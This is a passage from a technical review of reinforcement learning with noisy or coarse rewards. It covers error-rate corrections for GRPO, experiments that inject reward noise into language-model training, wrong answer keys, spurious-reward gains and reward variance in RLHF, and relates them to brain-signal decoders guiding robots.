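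The result also requires small learning steps, random errors, and updates that use answers from the current model. The model must occasionally produce a right answer from the start, because if p begins at 1, it stays there. Training must also go on long enough, so with a fixed budget, slower learning gives a worse result. The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* stopped after 1,410 steps, and the researchers do not claim to know where the noisy runs would have ended.

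### When training holds the model near its starting point

The equation also leaves out the penalty that many training runs subtract from the reward. This penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from where it started, and it does not shrink when the reward does. Without normalisation, the average objective is J × true reward − β × KL plus a constant, where β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy for that objective is the same as for a perfect reward with a penalty weight of β/J, so a J of 0.43 has the same effect on the endpoint as making the penalty 2.3 times as strong.

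El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove the corresponding result with normalisation. If the model starts out right with probability s₀, its probability of being right after each full round of optimisation is

1 / [1 + ((1 − s₀)/s₀) × exp(−J/(βσ))]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward before the round. Repeating this leads to a final accuracy that is strictly lower with noise than without, however long training lasts. The model still ends up better than it started as long as J is positive.

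How much "strictly lower" the final accuracy is depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. For a model that starts at 20 per cent with β set to 1, the formula gives a final accuracy of 68 per cent with a perfect reward and 37 per cent with the maze decoder's error rates. With β at 0.001, both are so close to 100 per cent that no experiment could tell them apart. *Rate or Fate?* also finds that a KL penalty stops the model at an intermediate accuracy, so the two papers agree under the same assumptions. A lasting loss of accuracy is a serious worry when the penalty is strong, but the slowdown matters more when it is weak.

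### Correcting the reward

If the two error rates are known, solving the relation for the true reward gives a correction:

corrected reward = (proxy reward − e₀) / J

At the maze decoder's error rates, the correction turns an observed 1 into 1.70 and an observed 0 into −0.63. The corrected reward averages 0.70 × 1.70 − 0.30 × 0.63 = 1 for a right move and 0 for a wrong one. Each corrected reward differs from the true value, but the average matches it.

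Wang and colleagues derive this correction for any two reward values and extend it to more than two. A decoder that sorted moves into right, slightly wrong and badly wrong would have a three-by-three confusion matrix, and multiplying the list of true reward values by the inverse of that matrix gives the corrected ones. They also prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the best policy, given a suitable schedule of learning rates. However, the correction increases the variance of the rewards, which grows as 1/J². For a right move, the variance is 1.1 with the maze decoder and about 25 when J is 0.1, where the corrected rewards are 5.5 and −4.5. As J approaches zero the correction becomes useless, and at zero it is undefined. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing corrected and uncorrected rewards, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias.

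The correction repairs the offset and scale of the reward, but it cannot reduce the number of observations in the table above, because it multiplies both the gap between two actions and the noise by 1/J. In the example with the wandering agent, corrected rewards give 15 for finishing and 0 for a hundred wrong steps, as a perfect decoder would. They also restore the balance between the decoded reward and anything measured without error, such as the bonus for finishing or a KL penalty.

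Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction and propose an alternative, the forward correction, that needs only the false-penalty rate. It leaves the reward alone and multiplies each answer's gradient by a weight:

weight = e₁ if the answer earned a reward, e₁ − 1 if it did not

With e₁ at 0.30, the weights are +0.30 and −0.70. The average weight is 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0 for a right answer and 0.27 × 0.30 − 0.73 × 0.70 = −0.43, or −J, for a wrong one. So on average, only the wrong answers contribute to the update, which lowers their probability. Since all the probabilities sum to 1, the total probability of right answers rises by the same amount. The expected update is J times the one a perfect reward would give. No weight is larger than 1 in magnitude, so the variance stays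 bounded.

The false-reward rate isn't needed because the weight is just the proxy reward minus the constant 1 − e₁, which acts as a baseline. The uncorrected reward therefore already gives the right direction on average. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but say the constant matters in practice because real training uses small batches and clips large updates.

GRPO's normalisation cancels any correction that only rescales and shifts a two-valued reward. If one of four answers earns a reward, the advantages are 1.73 for that answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Replacing the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 with the corrected values 1.70, −0.63, −0.63, −0.63 shifts the average and multiplies the standard deviation by 1/J. Subtracting the new average and dividing by the new standard deviation gives 1.73 and −0.58 again. A researcher who added such a correction to ordinary GRPO would therefore be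 running the uncorrected method without knowing it.

Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly. As a result, training on a group in which every answer fails makes all of those answers less likely, whereas ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from it.

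### What the corrections achieved

Cai and colleagues trained four small language models on mathematics problems and averaged their scores over six benchmarks. When artificial errors were added to the rewards, at a false-reward rate of 0.1 and a false-penalty rate of 0.2, both corrections brought the models' scores close to those from training with perfect rewards.

The gains were smaller with the natural errors of a rule-based answer checker. The researchers had a second model recheck a sample of rejected answers, used the results to estimate the false-penalty rate, and applied the forward correction. This raised the average score from 31.6 to 33.7 per cent for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 41.1 to 43.1 per cent for one with 7 billion. Across all four models, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 2.4 points. Three of the four models did worse with rechecking alone than with the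 plain checker, even though rechecking repairs some of the false penalties.

The most dramatic result, and the hardest to explain, came when Cai and colleagues made the false-penalty rate depend on how an answer was formatted. The rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, with a false-reward rate of 0.2. J was positive in both cases, at 0.75 and 0.35, yet uncorrected training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent. The backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent. In another comparison, uncorrected noisy training cut a Llama model's score on a set of school science questions from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent, and both corrections prevented the loss.

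The theory of random errors does not predict damage on this scale. Errors that depend on format are not random, and such errors may explain the Qwen result, but then a correction that assumes one fixed pair of error rates should not have repaired the damage so completely. The corrected runs also dropped group normalisation, and the main comparison has no uncorrected run without it, so some of the benefit may come from dropping that step rather than from the correction.

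### Finding out the error rates

Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates during training by collecting repeated rewards for the same action in the same state and treating the most common value as the true reward. This works only if the true reward for that action in that state never varies. Otherwise, a mixture of 1s and 0s could come from decoder errors or from an action that sometimes fails.

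Measuring error rates beforehand is closer to what an experimenter with an EEG cap would do. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained programs that operate a desktop computer, using a vision model's verdict on the final screenshot as the reward. They set aside a third of their own tasks to measure how often the verdicts were wrong on each operating system, then applied the backward correction with those rates. Success rates were 5.1 percentage points higher on average than with the raw verdicts.

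The estimate has to be reasonably close, though not perfect. In the wandering-agent example, suppose the experimenter believes the false-reward rate is 0.17 when it is 0.27. Each wrong step still earns about 0.19 on average after correction, so a hundred of them earn 19, and wandering is again more rewarding than finishing, which earns 15. The arm experiment's calibration included about 70 deliberately wrong moves. With 70 moves, the standard error for a rate of 0.27 is about 0.05, so an underestimate that large would occur by chance around one time in thirty, even if the decoder behaved exactly as it did during calibration.

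Cai and colleagues tested their corrections with wrong estimates of the error rates. The backward correction worked well when they underestimated the total error but lost accuracy when they overestimated it, because the denominator became too small and magnified the noise. They found this tolerance of underestimates on single-answer tasks, where a leftover offset does no harm. Wrong values of e₁ had little effect on the forward correction, as expected, since they change a constant baseline.

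Their rechecking scheme could be adapted to bodily signals. It rechecks each rejected answer with a probability of 0.1 and multiplies the number of overturned rejections by ten to estimate the number of false penalties. If a checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and a recheck overturns 12 of 60 rejections, there are an estimated 120 false penalties, and the estimated share of right answers that were rejected is 120/520, or 0.23. An experimenter could ask an observer to review a random tenth of the penalised moves and press a button to confirm or overturn each penalty. The calculation assumes that every accepted answer is right, which is nearly true for a strict answer checker. A decoder that misses a quarter of all mistakes would reward many wrong moves, so the observer would have to review a sample of the rewarded moves as well.

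## Experiments that add known amounts of noise to the reward

When researchers corrupt a language model's reward at random, the model usually still learns but ends training with a lower score. The drop ranges from almost nothing to 30 percentage points, depending on the model, the training method and whether the errors fall on single answers or on whole groups of answers. Wrong answer keys do a different kind of damage, and the corrections tried so far do not repair it.

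The best-controlled evidence on reward noise comes from training language models, because an automatic checker gives nearly error-free rewards that researchers can flip with any probability they choose. They can start several runs from the same model, change only the noise, and score every trained model using the checker's original, unflipped rewards.

Even the clean reward has errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A "clean" run with that checker would have a J of about 0.9.

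### Flipping single verdicts

*Rate or Fate?* tests its prediction that random errors slow learning as long as J is positive. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to write Python programs. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the output, gave the true verdict on each program, and the researchers flipped these verdicts independently at fixed rates. They used 10,239 training problems with eight attempts at each, set the KL penalty to zero and ran every setting five times.

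Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. After training on true verdicts, it solved 20.8 per cent. With a false-reward rate of 0.2 and a false-penalty rate of 0.1 (J = 0.7), it solved 18.6 per cent. At a J of 0.3, it solved 16.0 per cent when all the errors were false penalties and 14.6 per cent when all were false rewards. At a J of zero, it solved 13.4 per cent, only slightly more than before training.

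At a J of −0.1, the score fell to 0.16 per cent, so a reward only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The researchers suspect that the training software added to the collapse, because a failing model may write longer answers and the software gives no reward to answers it cuts off.

False rewards did more harm than false penalties at the same J. *Rate or Fate?* presents this as support for its formula for late training, but that formula predicts that false penalties do more harm. The start of training explains the result better. Under GRPO, the speed of learning depends on J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When 12.8 per cent of answers are right, J/σ is 2.99 for a perfect reward, 1.56 with false penalties alone and 0.68 with false rewards alone. False rewards slow learning more at this stage because most answers are wrong, so false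 rewards can occur more often than false penalties and raise σ more.

The calculation predicts that the two noisy runs would initially learn at 52 and 23 per cent of the clean run's speed, and their measured gains were 40 and 23 per cent of the clean gain. It is only a rough guide, since it also predicts 52 per cent for the run with a J of 0.7, which achieved 73 per cent of the clean gain. It treats all problems as equally hard and ignores the small size of the groups. With false penalties alone, about 73 per cent of groups of eight would contain no reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

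### Why slower learning ends in a lower score

All of these runs stopped after 1,410 updates. If noise halves the speed of learning, a noisy run at update 1,410 has progressed only as far as a clean run at update 705. Its score is lower than the clean run's at the stopping point, even if both would eventually reach the same level.

To distinguish slow learning from a permanent loss, researchers would have to continue the noisy runs until their scores levelled off. In *Rate or Fate?*, accuracy rose throughout training in every setting with a positive J, which is consistent with slow learning but does not rule out a permanent loss.

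*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* gives mixed evidence on whether more training would have helped the models trained with noise. When the researchers flipped 10 per cent of verdicts answer by answer, Qwen3 8B reached its best score at update 249 on average, close to the last evaluation at 259, so it may still have been improving. GLM4 9B, a model from another family, reached its best score at update 59 and then declined from 86.6 to 83.5 per cent. More training would not obviously have helped it, although this was a single run, and the clean runs also declined somewhat after their best scores.

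### Flipping a whole group at once

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also compares errors that affect single answers with errors shared by a group. The models solved short Python problems with three unit tests each, and the score was roughly the share of tests passed on 90 held-out problems. Qwen3 8B started at 48.7 per cent and reached 90.0 per cent with a clean reward. When the researchers flipped the verdicts on entire groups of answers 10 per cent of the time, the best score was 89.1 per cent. It was 86.4 per cent when they flipped the verdicts on 10 per cent of answers separately, and 85.4 per cent when they flipped individual test results.

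J is 0.8 in all of these cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The difference comes from how GRPO compares answers. Suppose seven of eight answers are right. The wrong one normally gets an advantage of −2.6. A group flip changes this to +2.6, so with 10 per cent noise the average is −2.1, which still pushes the model in the right direction. If all eight answers are right, a group flip makes every reward zero. The rewards are still equal, so the model does not change.

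Separate flips do more damage to a group in which every answer is right. There is a 57 per cent chance that at least one of the eight answers will lose its reward. When that happens, training pushes the model away from a right answer as strongly as it would from a wrong one. Groups like this become more common as the model improves.

Group flips did little measurable harm at noise rates up to 30 per cent. Averaged over two late evaluations, scores stayed within 1 point of the clean run at rates up to 20 per cent and fell by 2 points at 30 per cent. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 per cent noise, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The harm was clear at 40 per cent, where the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 81.4 to 75.6 per cent.

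*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported even greater tolerance in mathematics when rewards were flipped question by question. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.85 per cent without noise. J was 0.2, but the model still made 95 per cent of the gain it made without noise. When rewards were flipped on 50 per cent of questions, which makes J zero, the model did not learn.

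Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from a different family, collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the reward on 30 per cent of questions. J was then 0.4, and at that value the equation for average behaviour predicts only slower learning. The equation leaves out whatever made the two models differ, so the training method alone cannot explain Qwen's tolerance.

The effect of noise also depends on the training settings. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in the experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, depending strongly on the model. These runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, which can make part of the drop permanent. They also left out ratio clipping, a common safeguard that removes the incentive to change the probability of a token (a word fragment) by more than about a fifth in one round of updates.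 When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, the score with noisy rewards rose by about 6 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues' correction recovered the performance lost to artificial noise. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored higher than it had with clean rewards. Removing the bias from a noisy reward cannot by itself make it better than a perfect one, so the correction may have had some other stabilising effect. With existing reward models, whose error rates the researchers had to estimate, the correction raised scores by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

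### Wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the idea that this kind of training tolerates bad data. They studied errors in the answer key, which make the checker reward the same wrong answer every time. They started with a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys made from the model's own mistakes. The model's MATH-500 score came within 5 points of its score after training on correct keys.

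Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some keys gave the right answer in a format that the checker did not recognise. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, then used a symbolic checker and GPT-5 to find keys that matched one. Removing those keys cut the dataset by 16.4 per cent.

Some right keys may remain. Finding eight right keys in a sample of 20 would be unlikely if only 16 per cent were right, although the researchers found no mistakes by the GPT-5 judge in their final check of 100 examples.

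After training on the 12,769 remaining problems, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with correct answer keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box.

A wrong answer key differs from a random flip because it affects the same question in the same way every time. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a fifth of its wrong answers match the wrong key. Right answers never earn a reward, so the false-penalty rate is 1, and the false-reward rate is 0.2. J for that question is therefore −0.2, and further training makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer in the key.

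If half the questions have keys like this and the other half have correct ones, J averages 0.4, the same as with 30 per cent random flips. With random flips, J is 0.4 on every question and the model can improve on all of them, but with the wrong keys, J is 1 on half the questions and −0.2 on the rest. More training would then reinforce the errors on the wrongly keyed questions, except where what the model learns from the correctly keyed ones carries over.

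Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were especially easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes. During training, the model earned 149 per cent more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

Random numbers between 1 and 1,000 worked even worse as answer keys, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. Few answers could have matched such a key, but a single accidental match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9. A few large updates based on coincidence may therefore have caused part of the damage.

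### Corrections and real mistakes

Zhu and Kang then made half of the keys wrong and tried five modified training methods, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which they supplied with the true noise rates. None of the methods improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points across all the benchmarks, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues' success with artificial noise, because their correction assumes that every question has the same error rates, and knowing that half of the keys are wrong does not identify the wrong ones.

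The researchers also tested naturally occurring human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them by hand. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The forward correction again gave no consistent improvement.

At similar noise rates, wrong keys and random flips cause more similar losses than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's model lost about 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the keys were wrong, less than Qwen3 8B lost when 10 per cent of its answers had flipped verdicts. With half the keys wrong, the loss on MATH-500 was a little over 3 points, while Lv and colleagues found a loss of 3.8 points with 40 per cent flips. These comparisons are loose because the models and tasks differ.

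The main disagreement is therefore about which errors more training can fix. Repeated tries average out random errors, but not those caused by a wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang object to Lv and colleagues' experiment because real checkers usually apply fixed rules, so their errors tend to repeat.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* also reports that models can improve when the reward contains no information. Shao and colleagues gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, so J was zero. Qwen's mathematics models still improved greatly on MATH-500, but several other model families did not show similar gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, with similar results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

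Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to ratio clipping. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, but clipping can upset the balance. Once the probability has moved by more than a fifth in either direction during a round of updates, clipping blocks pushes further in that direction but allows pushes back. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. It would have to reach 1.02 to trigger the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only bias it upward. A token at 0.5 can reach both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward biases roughly balance.

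Clipping would therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. That would raise the score if the likely answers were right, and they might be, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to have seen many of the MATH-500 problems during its original training. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60 per cent of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent.

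Qwen's general strength in mathematics could also have explained the earlier gains. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. The researchers concluded that memorisation rather than mathematical strength explained the earlier gains. But calculating long expressions requires different skills from solving competition problems, so strength in one may not help with the other.

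*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the memorisation to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had genuinely learned to solve.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and memorisation as full explanations of the gains from random rewards. They derive a limit on the size of the clipping bias and argue that the bias is too weak to provide a useful learning signal. They say clipping makes the model's answers more predictable but not necessarily better. They also found such gains in Llama and QwQ models, which memorisation by Qwen's mathematics models cannot explain. Chen and colleagues also describe work by Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent gains from random rewards and attributed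 the reported gains to training details and flawed evaluation.

There is good evidence that Qwen memorised MATH-500, but memorisation may not explain every reported gain. A higher score after training does not prove that the reward was informative, since formatting alone can raise a score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when questions were in the standard chat format, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it back to its score without that format.

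The same doubt applies to Lv and colleagues' result, since they also used a Qwen model and MATH-500. Part of the rise from 4.82 per cent may reflect better formatting or memorised answers. But the model learned nothing in their run with 50 per cent flips, so the gain at 40 per cent must have depended on the small amount of information left in the reward. An experiment with brain signals could include a similar control by training one robot on the decoder's outputs and another on the same outputs in shuffled order.

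### The results side by side

Scores in the table are percentages. Where only the difference from clean training is available, the table gives that difference in percentage points.

| Noise | Rate | Model and task | Clean score | Noisy score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False penalties, answer by answer | 70% of right answers | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20.8 | 16.0 | *Rate or Fate?* |
| False rewards, answer by answer | 70% of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20.8 | 14.6 | *Rate or Fate?* |
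| Both, answer by answer | 20% of wrong answers, 10% of right | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20.8 | 18.6 | *Rate or Fate?* |
| Both, answer by answer | 60% of wrong answers, 50% of right | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20.8 | 0.16 | *Rate or Fate?* |
| Flips shared by a group | 10% | Qwen3 8B, Python | 90.0 | 89.1 | *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* |
| Flips of single answers | 10% | Qwen3 8B, Python | 90.0 | 86.4 | *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* |
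| Flips of whole questions | 40% | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 75.85 | 72.02 | Lv and colleagues |
| Flips of whole questions | 30% | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | – | Collapse | Lv and colleagues |
| Random flips without clipping | Fixed in advance | Several models | – | 0.2 to 30.7 lower | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Model's own mistakes as answer key | 100% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | – | 9.0 lower | Zhu and Kang |
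| Human mistakes in answer key | 62% | Five models, database queries | – | 5.7 to 12.1 lower | Zhu and Kang |

### What carries over to bodily signals

The ErrP decoder in Xu and colleagues' maze had a J of 0.43, within the range where Qwen2.5-3B still learned. However, Qwen2.5-3B's two passes through its training problems used about 164,000 scored answers. A person watching one move every 1.5 seconds would need about 68 hours to provide that many verdicts. Simple tasks need far fewer, and Iturrate and colleagues' robot arm learned usable routes within a hundred moves. Even so, slower learning in a brain-signal experiment takes more of the volunteer's time and attention, whereas in language-model training it takes more computing time.

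A decoder reads each brain response separately, so its random errors are more like flips of single answers than flips of whole groups. The high tolerance for group flips is therefore a poor guide to how much decoder error a robot could withstand. An observer's misunderstanding, such as taking a safe detour for a mistake, may recur every time, so it is more like a wrong answer key. Calibration on obvious mistakes would not reveal it.

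The learners also differed greatly in what they knew at the start. The Qwen models had already learned a lot of mathematics and programming before they were trained on corrupted rewards, so even a weak signal could bring out those abilities. The robot arm had to learn where to go from the reward alone.

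## Rewards that carry only part of the information

How much a policy can learn from a decoder depends on the policy's current behavior as well as on the decoder's Youden index (J). As the policy makes fewer mistakes, it learns less from the same decoder. Even with a reward that ranks every action correctly, the policy can learn very slowly if the actions it usually takes earn nearly the same score.

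### When mistakes become rare

The decoder in Xu and colleagues' maze detected 73 per cent of wrong moves and raised false alarms on 30 per cent of right ones. If an agent makes 2,000 moves and half are wrong, the decoder penalises 730 wrong moves and 300 right ones, so 71 per cent of its penalties fall on wrong moves. If only one move in twenty is wrong, it penalises 73 wrong moves and 570 right ones, and that share drops to 11 per cent.

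J is 0.43 in both cases, and a right move still earns 0.43 more on average than a wrong one. But when there are few mistakes, most of the variation in the reward comes from the decoder's errors. If p is the share of moves that are wrong and m is the average proxy reward, the fraction of the variance that reflects true differences is

J²p(1 − p) / [m(1 − m)]

The numerator is the variance the reward would have if each move earned the average reward for its type, right or wrong. The denominator is the total variance of the actual 0-or-1 reward.

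| Moves that are wrong | Penalties that fall on wrong moves | Reward variance from true differences | GRPO learning speed, compared with a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 18.5% | 43% |
| 20% | 38% | 12.5% | 35% |
| 5% | 11% | 4.0% | 20% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.9% | 9% |

The last column compares J/σ with its value for a perfect reward. In *Rate or Fate?*, J/σ is the gap between GRPO's advantages for right and wrong answers. With a perfect reward, the standard deviation σ falls from 0.50 to 0.22 as the share of mistakes falls from a half to a twentieth, so dividing by σ makes each remaining mistake count for more. With the maze decoder, σ falls only from 0.50 to 0.47 because the false alarms continue. As the policy improves, its signal therefore becomes much weaker relative to that of a perfect reward, even though the decoder has not changed.

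A stricter threshold helps a little when wrong moves are rare. Suppose the decoder's scores for right and wrong moves follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Raising the threshold until only 5 per cent of right moves trigger an alarm would cut the detection rate to about 31 per cent and J to 0.26. The useful share of the variance would still rise from 4.0 to 5.3 per cent if one move in twenty were wrong, but it would fall from 18.5 to 11 per cent if half were. So the threshold with the highest J is not always the best one for training.

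Another option is to collect the feedback before training. Xu and colleagues showed people randomly generated demonstrations and built an auxiliary reward from the decoded responses, so the share of wrong moves did not depend on the agent's skill. However, the demonstrations may not include the situations a trained agent encounters.

### Labels and probabilities

A robot cannot rank two acceptable actions from a signal that shows only whether the observer noticed an error. If the observer's brain responds neither to a smooth handover of a glass nor to a slightly awkward one, both get the same average reward, however often the robot repeats them.

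*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the loss in performance from this kind of coarseness in a task with an exact score. A model drew boxes around objects in photographs, and the score was the overlap between its box and the correct one. Some models trained on the full score, others on a pass mark of 0.5 or 0.75. All of them got about 78 per cent of boxes past an overlap of 0.5. The pass-or-fail models fell behind those trained on the full score at overlaps above their own pass mark, and more attempts per image did not help them catch up. The training method differed along with the reward, but the losses appeared in the range where the pass-or-fail reward did not distinguish better boxes from worse ones.

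Thresholding a brain signal loses less information when the signal is noisy, because noise that enters before the threshold makes the chance of detection depend on the size of the error. Iwane and colleagues' decoder detected large cursor errors more often than small ones, so averaging even yes-or-no labels over enough repetitions would rank the errors by size. Small differences are lost only when the observer doesn't respond to them.

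The decoder's probability is still more informative than a label, because it separates doubtful readings from clear ones. Under the same assumption of normally distributed scores, choosing between an always-right and an always-wrong action takes about four tries of each with probabilities, compared with six with labels. For actions that are right 60 and 50 per cent of the time, it takes about 540 tries of each with probabilities, compared with 730 with labels. The reduction is useful for someone wearing an EEG cap, but it does not make up for a poor decoder.

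These figures assume that the decoder is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the moves to which it gives an error probability of 0.8 are errors. Calibration depends on how often errors occur. If one move in five is wrong, as in the calibration for Iturrate and colleagues' robot arm, an alarm from the maze decoder would have a 38 per cent chance of being correct. If one move in twenty is wrong, that chance falls to 11 per cent.

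That mismatch is mostly harmless for learning. It affects all moves alike, so the better move still has the higher average reward. Correcting the probabilities as the policy improved would even narrow the gap in average reward between right and wrong moves, from about 0.12 to 0.04 in this example.

Other kinds of miscalibration matter more. An overconfident decoder that reports almost everything as 0.01 or 0.99 is effectively producing labels again. A decoder that is overconfident about some moves and underconfident about others can reverse their ranking, and repetition will not correct this. When the decoded reward is added to a task's own reward, the scale of the decoded reward also determines its weight.

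A graded signal can also mislead an agent if it does not rise in proportion to the harm. Suppose the harm from an error is proportional to its angle. At the detection rates that Iwane and colleagues measured, an agent that is always 20 degrees off would be penalised on 62 per cent of its moves. An agent that is 60 degrees off half the time and otherwise accurate would be penalised on only 50 per cent, so it would earn a higher reward despite doing more harm on average. Using the decoder's probability estimates as the reward would not necessarily fix this, since they levelled off at around 30 degrees.

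### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a network called a reward model to score a language model's outputs, usually using people's choices between pairs of outputs. They then train the language model on those scores, often with a KL penalty. Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

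Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can rank them perfectly even though the scores barely differ. Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over outputs sampled from the current policy for a given prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such outputs.

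Their main theorem gives a minimum for the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The minimum grows in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of eight at least doubles it. This applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. It is only a lower limit, which means that low variance guarantees slow learning but high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

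The simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each output, shows why. The gradient for an output y is

π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

If the outputs that the policy produces often all earn nearly the same reward, the bracket is small for each of them. For a rare output, π(y) is small, even if that output would earn far more. The gradient is therefore close to zero. The harder part of the proof shows that the gradient also can't grow quickly during training.

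A second theorem shows that, for this simple kind of policy, training can take arbitrarily long with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if the model gives all the likely outputs almost the same score. The policy can find a good output reasonably quickly with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores that output much higher than the rest. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy, because a model may give clearly different scores to the outputs of one policy but not to those of another.

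### What the experiments found

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the example outputs came from Pythia. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale.

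The sixth model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11. The other five ranked 59 to 66 per cent of Pythia's outputs correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the sixth model raised the true reward significantly more slowly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect models worked better than training with ArmoRM's own scores, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could decline.

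Across six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on Pythia's outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on outputs from Pythia and from other models, had the highest correlation, 0.94. Razin and colleagues built one of the six reward models to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, and they point out that the negative correlation therefore does not suggest that accuracy is harmful in general.

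Their tests with publicly available reward models show the opposite failure. The model with the highest reward variance under every policy tested produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

Accuracy also depended on which model produced the test examples. The reward model trained without any of Pythia's outputs was 76 per cent accurate on other models' outputs but only 59 per cent on Pythia's. A brain-signal decoder tested only on staged mistakes could similarly turn out to be less accurate on mistakes an agent makes itself.

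### Variance from noise

In Razin and colleagues' theorem, each output has a fixed score, so variance comes only from differences between outputs. A decoder adds variance by scoring the same move differently on different occasions. These random errors average out of the expected gradient, so the relevant quantity for a brain signal is the numerator from the base-rate calculation, J²p(1 − p). It falls from 0.046 to 0.009 as the share of wrong moves falls from a half to a twentieth, while the total variance an experimenter would record falls only from 0.25 to 0.22.

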